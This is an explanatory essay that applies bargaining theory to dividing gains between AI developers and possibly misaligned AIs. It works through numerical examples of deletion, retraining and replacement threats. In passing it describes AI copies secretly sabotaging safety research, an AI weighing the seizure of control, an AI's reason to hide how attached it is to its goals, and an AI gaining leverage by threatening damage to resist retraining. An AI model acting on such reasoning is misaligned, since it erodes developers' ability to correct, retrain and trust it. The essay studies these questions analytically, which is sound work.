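# Dividing the Gains from Cooperation Between Humans and AI: Bargaining Solutions, Threats and Fair Terms

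## The bargaining problem, and what copying, retraining and deletion add to it

A bargaining problem arises when two parties can both gain by working together but must agree on one of several possible sets of terms. A buyer and a seller haggling over a house face this problem, as do an employer and a trade union. Bargaining theory is a branch of economics and game theory (the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide). It covers how such parties will divide the gain, or how they ought to.

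AI safety researchers have begun to ask the same about people and AI systems. They usually consider a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes one possible trade with an AI that its developer has withdrawn from use. The AI points out where its running copies had secretly sabotaged safety research, and people promise it some future resources in return. Both sides could gain, but the established answers disagree on how much the AI should get. The mathematician John Nash eventually made the division depend on what each side could threaten to do to the other. The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, and later the philosopher David Gauthier, based it on the most that each side could hope to gain. Another philosopher, Alan Wertheimer, asked when a deal that benefits both sides still takes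 unfair advantage of one of them. They all wrote about bargaining between humans, but a developer can easily copy, retrain or delete an AI it bargains with.

### Feasible set, disagreement point and surplus

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gave the theory its modern form and illustrated it with two men, Bill and Jack, who have nine goods between them and no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box; Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each man assigns his own value to each good. The pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack, while the book is worth 2 to Bill and 4 to Jack. If they swap the book for the pen, Bill gains 8 and Jack gains 3. If Bill trades the book, whip, ball and bat for the pen, toy and knife, he gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Since each good can end up with either man, there are 512 possible outcomes, each with a total value for Bill and a total value for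 Jack.

The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs that two parties could reach by agreeing. It includes gambles, because Bill and Jack may agree to toss a coin between two trades, and an even chance of each is worth the average of the two. On a graph with Bill's gain on one axis and Jack's on the other, the gambles fill the gaps between the 512 points, so a straight line between any two points of the set stays inside it.

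The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the parties get if they reach no agreement. Without a deal, Bill and Jack would keep what they have, and Nash set the utility of that to zero for both. He could do this because utilities represent only a person's preferences, including preferences between gambles. The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as on a thermometer. Bill's and Jack's utilities are on different scales, so "12 for Bill and 5 for Jack" doesn't show that Bill did better out of the trade.

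That makes it hard to measure the cooperative surplus, which is the parties' total gain from agreeing, compared with what they would have without agreement. Adding two people's gains makes sense only if both scales share a unit. Money can supply one. If both sides value a shared resource in proportion to its amount, and can transfer it to each other, economists speak of transferable utility. The outer edge of the feasible set is then a straight line, along which each extra unit for one side is one less for the other, and the problem reduces to splitting a fixed sum.

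A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one point from the feasible set, given the disagreement point. Nash defined it as the amount of satisfaction each party should expect, or what the chance to bargain should be worth to each. That sounds like a prediction, but he also calls the chosen outcomes fair bargains in the same paper, and readers have since used his rule both to forecast deals and to judge them. The two uses differ when one side is far stronger than the other, because a good forecast of what a weak party will accept may be a poor guide to what anyone should offer it.

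Nash's bargainers are idealised people who are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's tastes. The 1950 paper also limits itself to the simple case in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so if Bill walks off, Jack still has his pen. This assumption matters more for AI. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats can play a role. A threat point is a disagreement point produced by the actions each side has threatened to take if talks fail, and it can leave the parties much worse off than they were when they met.

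### When an AI counts as a party

According to the *Taxonomy*, any deal with an AI requires at least that the AI behave better when people offer the deal than when they do not, and that its behaviour respond to whether they keep their side. Rocks and calculators fail this test. An AI could pass it without having feelings or one steady set of goals. A system that acts on different goals under different prompts might still take a small offer, carry it out and stop there, though more valuable deals would probably require strategic reasoning and a fair grasp of its own situation.

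Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that bargaining theory requires two parties who can have distinct preferences and can affect each other's payoffs, and a division between them that depends on what would happen if cooperation stopped. The parties don't need to negotiate explicitly. Mohseni infers preferences from what a system reliably does, much as economists infer a shopper's tastes from her purchases, and makes no claim about inner states. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at the research organisation Redwood Research, takes the same view in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, saying that AIs need only "act like they're able to make deals". The calculations that follow therefore don't assume that any AI is conscious.

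The requirement that each side can affect the other excludes much of what AI systems do. When a chatbot drafts an email on request and gets nothing for it, there is no bargaining problem, because the user already has everything the chatbot could offer. The problem arises when an AI would withhold work, or do it badly, unless it got something in return. If an AI has no goals of its own, the second party, as Mohseni notes, is whoever controls it. An apparent split between people and a machine would then be a split between two groups of people.

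Whether a given system has preferences that a payment can satisfy is an empirical question. Transformer reports an early test in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic gave the model Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving the experimenters. Some of the offers included a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of the model's choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time when offered one, but the money changed its behaviour no more than the promise that Fish would hear its objections. The model's response to the offers satisfies the minimal condition. It is much weaker evidence that the model valued money, and a theory of how to divide a resource must account for how much each side values it.

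### Two reasons to share

*Agenda*, a proposal for building the infrastructure needed to trade with partly misaligned AIs, separates two motives for giving something to an AI that qualifies as a party. People might care about the AI for its own sake, or about treating it fairly, and would then direct some resources towards its goals even if they controlled it completely. Or they might share out of self-interest, because when both sides have some power, trade usually leaves both better off than a fight would.

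Concern for an AI does not have to rest on consciousness, although many people assume it does. *Artificial Persons* (2026) collects views on which an AI could have moral standing without being conscious. Ladak, for instance, concludes that sufficiently complex preferences and goals may be enough. These views are contested, but the strategic motive does not depend on them and would apply even to an AI that nobody had any moral reason to care about.

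The two motives, prudence and concern, lead to different ideas of a fair deal. *Agenda* imagines an AI that thinks it has a 20% chance of seizing control of the world and offers to refrain in return for a fifth of whatever there is to divide. The developers then reveal defences the AI had not known about, which put its real chance nearer 5%, and its share shrinks to match. Someone sharing out of prudence would think the smaller share fair, because the terms reflect what each side could do alone. Someone sharing out of concern would see no reason for the cut, because the AI's interests and contribution are the same as before. If deletion became easier or security tighter, the prudent sharer could likewise offer less, but the concerned sharer would have no reason to change the offer.

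The two motives also support different views on whether payment should be conditional. A trader holds back payment until the other side delivers. But some AIs might want things that cost almost nothing to provide, and the *Taxonomy* raises the possibility that withholding such things would be immoral. If a developer provides them regardless, it has less to bargain with. Both motives may be present in the same deal, and a division that satisfies one can fail to satisfy the other.

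### The running example

A developer and an AI can together produce 100 units of a resource, such as computing time, which the developer could sell and the AI could use for its own projects. Each values the resource in proportion to the amount it receives, and either can transfer units to the other, so utility is transferable. Any agreement gives the developer between 0 and 100 units and the AI the rest.

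If the developer and the AI do not agree, the AI can only refuse to work, but the developer has four options. It can leave the AI idle, neither using nor altering it. This is the idle baseline, set at zero for both sides. It can retrain the AI, which gives the developer a system worth 30 units and leaves the AI 40 worse off by its present goals. It can delete the AI, which leaves the developer 5 worse off and the AI 60 worse off. Or it can use another system for the job, worth 30, and leave this one untouched. The numbers are invented so that the theories can be compared on the same facts.

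| If talks fail, the developer | Developer's payoff | AI's payoff | Cooperative surplus | Developer's share in deals both could accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaves the AI idle | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 to 100 |
| retrains the AI | 30 | −40 | 110 | 30 to 100 |
| deletes the AI | −5 | −60 | 165 | 0 to 100 |
| uses another system, leaves this one untouched | 30 | 0 | 70 | 30 to 100 |

The surplus is 100 minus the sum of the two payoffs without agreement. With deletion as the fallback, that sum is −65, so the surplus is 165, the largest in the table. The parties still produce only 100 units, and the other 65 is damage they avoid by agreeing. A developer could therefore increase the "gains from cooperation" by threatening something worse if the AI refused. This is a reason to check which fallback was used to measure the surplus in any proposal to divide it.

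The last column shows that requiring mutual benefit does little to narrow the possible splits. If the fallback is idleness or deletion, any human share from 0 to 100 leaves both sides at least as well off as no deal. For both retraining and replacement the range is 30 to 100, although the AI loses 40 if it is retrained and nothing if it is replaced. The harm to the AI does not affect these ranges because its share cannot go below zero anyway. It does matter in any solution that measures each side's gain from the disagreement point. Deletion would leave the AI at −60, so an AI that avoids it and receives 10 units is counted as gaining 70.

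Deletion and retraining also differ as threats. Deleting the AI leaves the developer 5 units worse off than leaving it idle, so a developer that cared only about its own payoff would not carry out the threat once talks had failed. Retraining gives the developer 30 units, and it might well retrain without meaning to pressure the AI. But if another system is available that also gives the developer 30, the choice between replacing the AI and retraining it matters only to the AI.

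Using another system is an outside option, which a party can take only by leaving the talks. It differs from what the party gets while talks are stalled, and the difference can change the outcome. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989), by the economists Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton, challenged the usual practice of treating outside options as disagreement payoffs. In their strategic analysis, an outside option has no effect on the deal unless the bargainer would actually leave to take it. A developer that already expects 50 units from the AI can't get more by pointing out that another system would give it 30, because leaving would make it 20 units worse off. Their laboratory experiment supported this prediction over the conventional one. So it will matter whether the 30 in the bottom row is where bargaining starts or only the least the developer will accept.

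The example is milder than the cases that worry AI safety researchers in two ways. Its AI cannot escape, sabotage anything or seize power, whereas the literature on such deals is mostly about AIs that might try. The floor at zero also means that no agreement can leave the AI below the idle baseline. Mohseni, who writes about a future where humans are the weaker side, points out that bargaining theory doesn't guarantee this. If the stronger party can harm the weaker one when talks fail, the weaker one may rationally accept terms that leave it worse off than if the two had never met.

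### What sets the three powers apart

An ordinary employer already has versions of the first and last rows of the table, since it can decline to hire someone or hire someone else. It can't lawfully do anything to a worker comparable to deletion or retraining, but the law currently does little to stop a company from doing either to an AI. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes AI systems as the property of the companies that make them, and contracts with them as unenforceable at best. It proposes giving advanced AIs rights to make contracts, hold property and sue. Some American states are moving the other way. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve states with bills that would deny AI systems consciousness or legal personhood, or that contain related provisions, and four that have passed them (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee).

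Deletion is the simplest of the three powers to fit into the theory, since all it does is lower what the AI gets without a deal. A deleted system can still have a payoff of −60, because the payoffs measure how far events go the way the AI's behaviour tends to steer them and do not depend on anything it experiences afterwards. An AI that works towards some result in the world has a reason to avoid deletion if deletion makes that result less likely. Salib and Goldstein likewise argue that either shutdown or reprogramming would stop the AI from achieving its goal.

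Retraining also lowers the AI's fallback, and it changes what the AI wants. Developers have a strong commercial reason to do it. In Salib and Goldstein's illustration, a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. This is a problem for bargaining theory, which takes each party's preferences as given and then looks for a division, because here one party can change the other's preferences. The −40 in the table is based on the goals the AI had before retraining. Afterwards there may be no system with those goals, and the new one might rate its situation at zero or be content to work for a single unit.

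It can also do so well before any talks begin. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AIs to be risk-averse about resources, so that each further unit matters less to them than the one before. If such an AI turned out to be misaligned, a modest, certain payment might buy its cooperation, where an AI that valued every unit equally would rather gamble on taking everything. The proposal has much to recommend it as a safety measure, but it also lets one side decide in advance how little the other will settle for. An AI trained this way would fall outside the running example, whose straight-line split requires both sides to value computing time in proportion to its amount.

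Copying can leave the AI's fallback and goals unchanged, but it changes the number of parties, or at least makes that number hard to state. If the developer needs only one AI for the job and has two identical copies, it can turn to the second when the first refuses, so refusing gives the first copy very little bargaining power. If the copies reason alike and face the same offer, however, they will tend to refuse together, leaving the developer in the same position as with one AI. Transformer points out that, in practice, it is unclear whether people would be dealing with a single chat session or the underlying model, and so whether a promise made by one session binds the rest. Mohseni mostly treats all the AI systems in use at a given time, including copies and variants, as one bargaining party. This keeps the mathematics manageable but assumes that the copies act together, which a developer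 with many copies would want to prevent. The table above has no row for copying because its two payoff columns assume one developer and one AI.

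## Shares set by threats: Nash's variable-threat solution

In 1950, Nash took the disagreement point as given and identified the agreement that two rational bargainers should reach. In 1953, he let the bargainers choose the disagreement point by threatening each other, and then applied his 1950 rule from that point. A developer that can idle, retrain, delete or replace an AI has this kind of choice, so the 1953 theory fits its situation better.

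### The product of gains

Under the 1950 rule, the solution is the agreement that gives the largest product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. For Bill and Jack, that agreement is a trade of four goods for three, in which Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball instead of handing it over, he would gain 14 and Jack 4, and the product would fall to 56.

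The rule is simpler when utility is transferable. The two gains then add up to a fixed sum, so their product is largest when they are equal. Nash described this as each bargainer getting the same money profit. Measured from the idle baseline, the developer and the AI gain 50 units each, for a product of 2,500. A 60/40 split would give a product of 2,400.

Nobody has an obvious reason to maximize a product of utilities, but Nash proved that only this rule meets all of his axioms, the conditions he thought any solution should meet.

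### What the axioms rule out

*The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a seminar for Nash's Nobel prize, lists four axioms. One is that the solution must stay the same if someone changes the zero or the unit of either party's utility scale. This excludes any rule that depends on comparing Bill's units with Jack's. Suppose the two men chose the trade with the largest total gain. Bill would keep the ball, because 14 and 4 make 18, while 12 and 5 make 17. Multiplying all of Jack's utilities by three doesn't change his preferences, but the totals become 26 and 27, so the choice flips. The products go from 56 and 60 to 168 and 180, so Nash's rule picks the same trade as before.

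The solution must also be efficient, meaning that no other available agreement is better for both parties. If a developer and an AI have 100 units to divide, they cannot settle for 40 each and waste the other 20. This axiom rules out strikes, walkouts and every other failure to agree when both sides could gain, although real negotiations often end that way.

Symmetry requires parties in mirror-image positions to get equal utilities. Nash described it as expressing equal bargaining skill. It rules out a bonus for being human, for being the tougher negotiator or for owning the machine. Ownership can still raise the developer's share, but only through what it lets the developer do if there is no deal.

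The most disputed axiom is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the feasible set shrinks but still contains the agreement the parties would have chosen, they must still choose it. If a law barred the AI in the running example from receiving more than 50 units, every split that favours the AI would disappear, while the developer could still receive up to 100. Under this axiom, the split from the idle baseline would stay at 50/50.

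Nash argued that if two people would settle on a certain bargain anyway, they should be willing to rule out some of the others beforehand, and this should not change where they settle. He later described a negotiation "unconcerned with more remote alternatives", in which a proposed deal competes only with slightly altered versions of itself. One can object that the splits favouring the AI were worth something to it, since it could have offered to drop them in return for a concession. The economist Eric van Damme told the Nobel seminar that this axiom is harder to defend than the others, and it is the one Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced.

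A short proof shows that only one rule satisfies the four axioms. We can rescale both utilities so that the agreement with the largest product of gains gives each party a gain of 1. No available agreement can then give the two a total gain above 2. If one did, a gamble that mixed a small chance of it with the first agreement would have a larger product. The feasible set therefore fits inside a symmetric square with one side on the line where the gains total 2. If that square were the feasible set, efficiency and symmetry would require the parties to choose (1, 1). Since (1, 1) is also in the smaller, actual set, the independence axiom requires them to choose it there too.

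### How threats set the disagreement point

Nash again reached his 1953 solution by two arguments, one from axioms and one from a model of the negotiation. In the model, each side first commits to a threat that it must carry out if talks fail. The two threats together determine the disagreement point. Each side then demands a payoff. If the demands are compatible, both sides get what they demanded; otherwise, both carry out their threats.

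This second stage has too many possible outcomes. Suppose the threat is only that the AI stays idle. If the developer demands 90 units and the AI demands 10, neither can do better by changing its own demand alone, and the same is true of 20 and 80. Nash solved this by assuming that the parties are slightly unsure which demands are compatible. Demands slightly above the available total then have some chance of success, which drops quickly as the excess grows. As the uncertainty shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches the agreement with the largest product of gains.

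Both sides can therefore predict the agreement that would follow from any pair of threats, and they choose their threats accordingly. A good threat improves the final terms for the side making it, however bad it would be to carry out.

The axiomatic argument adds two conditions to the original four. Each side must have a best threat, and neither side may improve its payoff by losing some of its possible actions. On this theory, a developer can never get a larger share by giving up the power to delete the AI.

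### The formula when utility is transferable

Transferable utility makes the best threats easy to find. Let S be the largest total that the two sides can produce together, and suppose their threats would leave the developer with *a* and the AI with *b*. The cooperative surplus is S − *a* − *b*, and each side gains half of it. The developer's share is its fallback plus half the surplus:

*a* + (S − *a* − *b*)/2 = (S + *a* − *b*)/2

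By the same reasoning, the AI's share is (S − *a* + *b*)/2. Since S is fixed, both shares depend only on the difference *a* − *b*. The developer wants this difference to be as large as possible and the AI wants it to be as small as possible, so the choice of threats is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side wins the other loses. John von Neumann, who founded game theory, had shown that every finite game of this sort has a value, an amount that one side can guarantee itself on average and that the other can prevent it from exceeding. Call this value D. The shares are then

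developer: (S + D)/2  AI: (S − D)/2

Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, credit this way of writing Nash's solution to the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, and give an example in which threats create an advantage that is otherwise hard to see. One player picks the top or bottom row of a table and the other picks the left or right column. The top row holds the payoffs (2, 1) and (−1, −2), and the bottom row holds (−2, −1) and (1, 2). The same payoffs are open to both players, and each can guarantee an average of 0. But by picking the top row, the row player can ensure a payoff exactly 1 higher than the column player's, whichever column the other picks. D is therefore 1, S is 3, and the solution gives the row player 2 and the column player 1.

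The developer's position is like the row player's, with larger numbers. The AI can only refuse to work, so the developer alone chooses the difference. The middle columns of the table below show what the developer gets from each fallback. The last two columns show what would change if the AI, unlike the one in the original example, could do damage that lowers the developer's payoff by 30 units and its own by 10, whatever the developer did.

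| If talks fail, the developer | Difference if the AI only refuses | Split (developer/AI) | Difference if the AI also does damage | Split (developer/AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaves the AI idle | 0 | 50/50 | −20 | 40/60 |
| deletes the AI | 55 | 77.5/22.5 | 35 | 67.5/32.5 |
| retrains the AI | 70 | 85/15 | 50 | 75/25 |
| uses another system, leaves this one untouched | 30 | 65/35 | 10 | 55/45 |

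Retraining is the developer's best threat, although deletion would hurt the AI more. Under deletion, the AI loses 60 and the developer loses 5, a difference of 55. Under retraining, the AI loses only 40 but the developer gains 30, a difference of 70. The cooperative surplus is a poor guide to the best threat, since it is largest under deletion (165, against 110 for retraining) but the developer gets a smaller share.

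Compared with the idle baseline, the threat of retraining moves 35 units from the AI to the developer, even though no retraining takes place. The amount depends on how much the AI would lose if it were retrained. Each further 10 units of loss lowers its share by 5, so at a loss of 70 instead of 40, the developer would get all 100. If the AI did not mind retraining at all, the threat would be no better than that of using another system, and the AI would get 35. The AI therefore has a reason to hide how attached it is to its goals. Nash's theory rules out such concealment by assuming that each side knows the other's preferences.

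The ability to do damage is worth 10 units to the AI, even if the AI never uses it. The damage would make the developer lose 20 units more than the AI, which reduces D from 70 to 50 and changes the split from 85/15 to 75/25. So each side has a reason to become more dangerous to the other, even when building up a threat uses resources that both could have shared.

### The CoCo value

A different calculation gives the same shares and shows more clearly where the threats enter. In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) split any two-person game with transferable utility into two simpler games. In the cooperative game, both players receive the average of their two payoffs, so they want the same thing. In the competitive game, each player receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A player's payoffs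 in the two games add up to its original payoff. Each player's "cooperative-competitive", or CoCo, value is the highest payoff available in the cooperative game plus that player's value in the competitive game.

In their example, two hot-dog vendors work in a beach town with 200 customers at the beach and 80 at the airport. Vendors who choose the same place share its customers equally. One vendor earns $3 per customer and the other $1. If each acts alone, both go to the beach and make $300 and $100. If the $3 vendor had the beach to itself and the other went to the airport, they would earn $600 and $80, or $680 together. In the cooperative game they split this total equally, for $340 each. In the competitive game both would go to the beach, where half the difference between their earnings is $100. The CoCo value adds that $100 to the more profitable vendor's share and subtracts it from the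 other's, giving them $440 and $240. To reach these amounts, the vendor at the beach pays the one at the airport $160 a day.

In the cooperative game, the developer and the AI each get 50. In the competitive game, the threat of retraining is worth 35 to the developer, so the split is again 85/15. If the AI can do damage, the competitive part falls to 25 and the split becomes 75/25. If an even split of the output would be fair, the competitive part is exactly the number of units that threats transfer from the AI to the developer.

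The agreement extends beyond these two methods. According to *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013), all the major solutions that allow for threats coincide when two fully informed players can pay each other. These include the solutions of Nash, Harsanyi, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten, some of whom were describing bargainers and others an arbitrator. Anyone who objects to the 85/15 split must therefore object to something these solutions share, above all the decision to let threats count.

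Kalai and Kalai defend their own version with five axioms. The most important one for an AI is that gaining an extra strategy never leaves a player with less. They say it is natural for an arbitrator to reward players for revealing more options, or at least not punish them, because this helps the pair reach the largest total. That is a good reason when the new option is a better place to sell hot dogs, but it doesn't cover an option whose only use is to hurt the other side. For example, if the developer could already delete or replace the AI, learning how to retrain it would raise the developer's share from 77.5 to 85, while the most they could produce together would stay at 100.

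### The case for letting threats count

The best argument for Nash's solution is that it predicts what rational parties would accept if they could bind themselves to their threats. Suppose someone proposes that the developer and the AI split the output equally. A developer that can commit itself to retraining has no selfish reason to agree, because it can expect 85 units by bargaining. The AI's best reply is to accept 15, because refusing would leave it at −40. A proposal that ignores these facts might be fairer, but something outside the bargain would have to make the stronger side comply.

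The political scientist Brian Barry argued in *Theories of Justice* that an arbitrator could not supply that, because two parties will not both accept one if either expects to do worse under the award than by bargaining directly. The developer will refuse an arbitrator known to always split the output equally, and the AI will refuse one who would give it fewer than 15 units. Only an arbitrator who reproduces the 85/15 split is acceptable to both. The range widens a little if arbitration saves money. If direct bargaining would cost each side 5 units, both would accept any award that gave the developer between 80 and 90.

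Barry's argument is convincing for arbitrators whom either party can reject. A court or regulator with authority over the developer doesn't need the developer's consent, so the argument gives no reason for public rules to copy the bargained split. The argument also concerns which awards the parties would accept, and a weak party may accept an unjust one. Barry himself distinguishes between theories that derive justice from bargaining and theories that connect it with impartiality.

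Kohlberg and Neyman apply the same mathematics to cases where few people would call the result fair. Their value is meant to measure what a position is worth to its holder, including any bribes the holder could extract by making trouble. They mention a municipal employee who can impose heavy costs on builders seeking permits. In one of their models, a large number of people can produce nothing without a regulator's approval, and the regulator's position is worth about a quarter of everything they produce. That seems a reasonable estimate of the temptation to take bribes, but it would be a poor reason to pay them. Likewise, the 85/15 split could correctly describe the developer's power without showing that the developer deserves 85 units.

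The formula is also useful to anyone who wants to weaken threats. In the regulator model, if withholding approval brought an expected punishment equal to half the lost output, the value of the position would fall from about 25% of the total to about 6%. For the developer, each unit of penalty for carrying out a threat reduces the share it can secure by half a unit. A penalty of 20 on retraining alone would reduce that share from 85 to 75, but the developer would then threaten deletion and get 77.5. With a penalty of at least 40 on retraining and at least 25 on deletion, neither threat would be better than using another system, and the split would become 65/35.

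### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

All these shares assume that the threats are binding. Nash wrote that a threat works only if the party that made it must carry it out, since doing so will not usually be "something A would want to do, just of itself". Van Damme describes the theory as relying on an umpire who enforces threats as well as contracts. Harsanyi includes the ability to make irrevocable threats in his definition of a cooperative game.

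Without an umpire to enforce it, the threat of deletion fails, because the AI knows that the developer would lose by carrying it out. Selten made this point part of game theory by requiring a rational plan to remain rational at every later stage of the game, including stages the players do not expect to reach. If deletion were the developer's only alternative to leaving the AI idle, the ability to commit to deletion would be worth 27.5 units to the developer, the difference between 77.5 and 50.

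Even without an umpire, the AI can expect to be retrained, because the developer would profit from it. But the developer would profit equally from using another system and leaving this one alone. The AI gets 15 units if it expects retraining and 35 if it expects to be left alone, so a small consideration on the developer's side, such as a licence fee for the other system or reluctance to alter this one, could change the AI's share by 20 units.

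The split also depends on how talks would end. Van Damme describes a model in which the two sides take turns making offers, and each rejection carries a small risk that talks break down for good. As that risk shrinks, the result approaches Nash's solution, measured from what the parties would get after a breakdown. If outside events might cut off talks between the developer and the AI, the fallback is whatever the developer would do next, and the split is 85/15 or 65/35. If talks end only when the developer walks away, retraining is an outside option worth less than the 50 units that two equally patient sides would each get, and Binmore, Shaked and Sutton's analysis implies that it has no effect on the deal. The threat to retrain would then also fail, even though the developer would gladly retrain once talks were over.

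The AI's threat to do damage is as weak as the threat of deletion. The AI would lose 10 units and gain nothing by carrying it out, so without commitment the developer can ignore it. If an outside event might end the talks and the developer would then retrain, the split goes back from 75/25 to 85/15. In that case, removing commitment takes away the AI's only threat but leaves the developer with its best one. Whether commitment favours the stronger side depends on which threats would be worth carrying out without it.

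A developer could try to enforce its threat itself, without an umpire. It might set up a system that deletes any AI that refuses to work and that staff cannot stop. Or it might deal with so many AIs that a reputation for carrying out its threats is worth more than the 5 units it loses with each deletion. The AI would have to believe that these arrangements are real, which may be hard for the developer to prove if it controls what the AI sees.

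The theory also needs an umpire to enforce promises. Once the AI has done the work, the developer holds 100 units and gains by keeping the 15 it promised. An AI that foresees this has no reason to start, and according to Salib and Goldstein, the contracts that might reassure it are currently unenforceable. A legal system could enforce the promises and refuse to enforce the threats, much as courts uphold ordinary contracts but not ones signed under duress. That would remove the threat of deletion from the bargaining, because it depends on a commitment to carry it out, but would not by itself remove the threat of retraining, which a developer may choose for ordinary commercial reasons if talks fail.

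## Shares set by equal relative concessions: Kalai–Smorodinsky and Gauthier

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a division that, unlike Nash's, depends on how well each side could have done in its best possible deal. They kept three of Nash's axioms (efficiency, symmetry and independence from the scale of anyone's utilities) and replaced the fourth, independence of irrelevant alternatives, with another. In 1986, David Gauthier reached the same division for two parties from an argument about what rational people will concede.

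### From two claims to one division

A party's claim is the most it could get from an agreement that the other would still accept. If the AI will stay idle without a deal, the developer gains from any positive share, so the AI can claim all 100 units. The developer can also claim all 100. The pair of claims, here (100, 100), is called the ideal point. It normally lies outside the feasible set because the two sides cannot both have their best deal.

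The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the last feasible point on the straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point. Each point on the line gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum possible gain, so the solution gives them the largest equal fraction that is feasible. With the idle baseline as the disagreement point, the solution is (50, 50), which is also the Nash solution.

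The two solutions can give different splits when something limits one side's claim. Suppose again that a law barred the AI from receiving more than 50 units. Nash's solution would stay at 50/50. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the AI's claim would fall to 50 and the line would run to (100, 50), giving a split of 66.7/33.3, with each side getting two-thirds of its claim. The law would reduce the AI's share by 16.7 units even though it still allows the even split.

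### Monotonicity in place of independence

Kalai and Smorodinsky's new axiom is monotonicity. It applies when the disagreement point and both claims stay fixed but the feasible set expands so that, whatever payoff the developer asks for, at least as much is left for the AI as before. It then requires that the AI does not end up with less.

Nash's solution can violate this. Suppose the developer and the AI cannot transfer units and must choose among three projects. The first is worth 100 to the developer and nothing to the AI, the second is the reverse, and the third is a joint project worth 75 to each. They can also draw lots between projects at any odds. Nash's solution is the joint project, where the product of gains is 5,625.

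Now a new joint project, worth 100 to the developer and 70 to the AI, replaces the old one. If the developer asks for 75, the AI can get 77.5, because they can give the new project a 75% chance and the AI's favourite a 25% chance. The AI can also get more than before at every other positive payoff for the developer. But Nash's solution is now the new project itself, where the product of the two payoffs is 7,000, so the AI's payoff falls from 75 to 70. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, both payoffs rise from 75 to 76.9.

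According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, the choice between independence and monotonicity is the main point of contention among the leading bargaining solutions. The case for monotonicity is that the AI's bargaining position has improved. Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, replies that this is not true in general. In the standard models of haggling, which lead to Nash's solution, a player's share can fall even though more is available to it at every level of the other's demand. So monotonicity is easier to defend as a rule for an arbitrator, who might not want to penalise a party because its options improved, than as a description of what bargainers do.

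### Gauthier's rule for concessions

Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) tried to show that people who care only about their own utility would have reason to accept moral constraints. It needed a division that such people would agree to and that was also impartial. Gauthier pictured bargaining in two steps, in which each party states its claim and then concedes part of it. He measured the size of a concession as a fraction of what the party stood to gain:

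relative concession = (claim − agreed payoff) / (claim − payoff without agreement)

The fraction is 0 if a party gets its whole claim and 1 if it does no better than without a deal. Changing the zero or the unit of a party's utility scale does not change the fraction, so nobody needs to compare one party's utilities with the other's. Gauthier's principle of minimax relative concession selects the agreement that minimizes the largest relative concession.

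He derived the principle from four conditions on rational bargaining:

- Each party claims as much as it can without driving the others away.
- Each supposes that some set of concessions exists that every rational party would accept, since otherwise there would be no point in talking.
- Each is willing to make a concession if it is no larger, as a fraction, than the largest one it thinks another rational party would make.
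- Nobody concedes more than the second and third conditions require.

With the retraining threat point, (30, −40), the developer can claim at most 100 units and the AI at most 70, because the developer would refuse any share below 30. The developer therefore has a possible gain of 70 and the AI a possible gain of 110. Under Nash's 85/15 split, the developer would give up 15 of its 70 (21.4%) and the AI 55 of its 110 (50%). The AI can object that neither side needs to concede that much. At 72.8/27.2, each side gives up 38.9%, and any other division would make one of them give up a larger percentage.

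With two parties, the larger concession is smallest when both give up the same fraction of their possible gain. If one side were giving up a larger fraction, a small change in its favour would reduce the larger concession. Equal concessions also mean that both sides keep the same fraction, in this case 61.1%. The outcome is therefore on the line from the disagreement point to the ideal point, so Gauthier's principle and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution agree. However, Gauthier would have objected to the starting point, because he excluded positions gained by coercion.

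### Why the AI gets more than under Nash

The table compares the two solutions for all four of the developer's fallbacks, assuming that the AI can only refuse to work.

| If talks fail, the developer | Claims (developer/AI) | Relative concession by each side | Kalai–Smorodinsky split | Nash split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaves the AI idle | 100/100 | 50% | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| uses another system, leaves this one untouched | 100/70 | 50% | 65/35 | 65/35 |
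| deletes the AI | 100/100 | 37.7% | 60.4/39.6 | 77.5/22.5 |
| retrains the AI | 100/70 | 38.9% | 72.8/27.2 | 85/15 |

The solutions differ only in the last two rows, where the developer's fallback would leave the AI below zero. To avoid a payoff of −40, the AI would accept terms that left it at −39, but it has nothing of its own to pay with, so the worst deal it can make is to work for nothing. The developer can therefore claim at most 100.

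If the AI had resources to hand over, the developer could claim up to 140. Each side would then have a possible gain of 110, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky split would be 85/15, the same as Nash's. Capping the developer's claim at 100 leaves the 85/15 split available, so Nash's split stays the same under the independence axiom. The Kalai–Smorodinsky split changes with the cap and gives the AI 12.2 units more.

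The cap also makes threatening to harm the AI less profitable for the developer. If the AI's loss from retraining rose from 40 to 50, Nash's solution would transfer another 5 units to the developer, but Kalai–Smorodinsky would transfer only 1.4. At a loss of 70, where Nash's solution gives the developer everything, the AI would still get 23.3. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the developer would get less by threatening deletion than by using another system (60.4 units against 65), whereas under Nash's solution it would get more.

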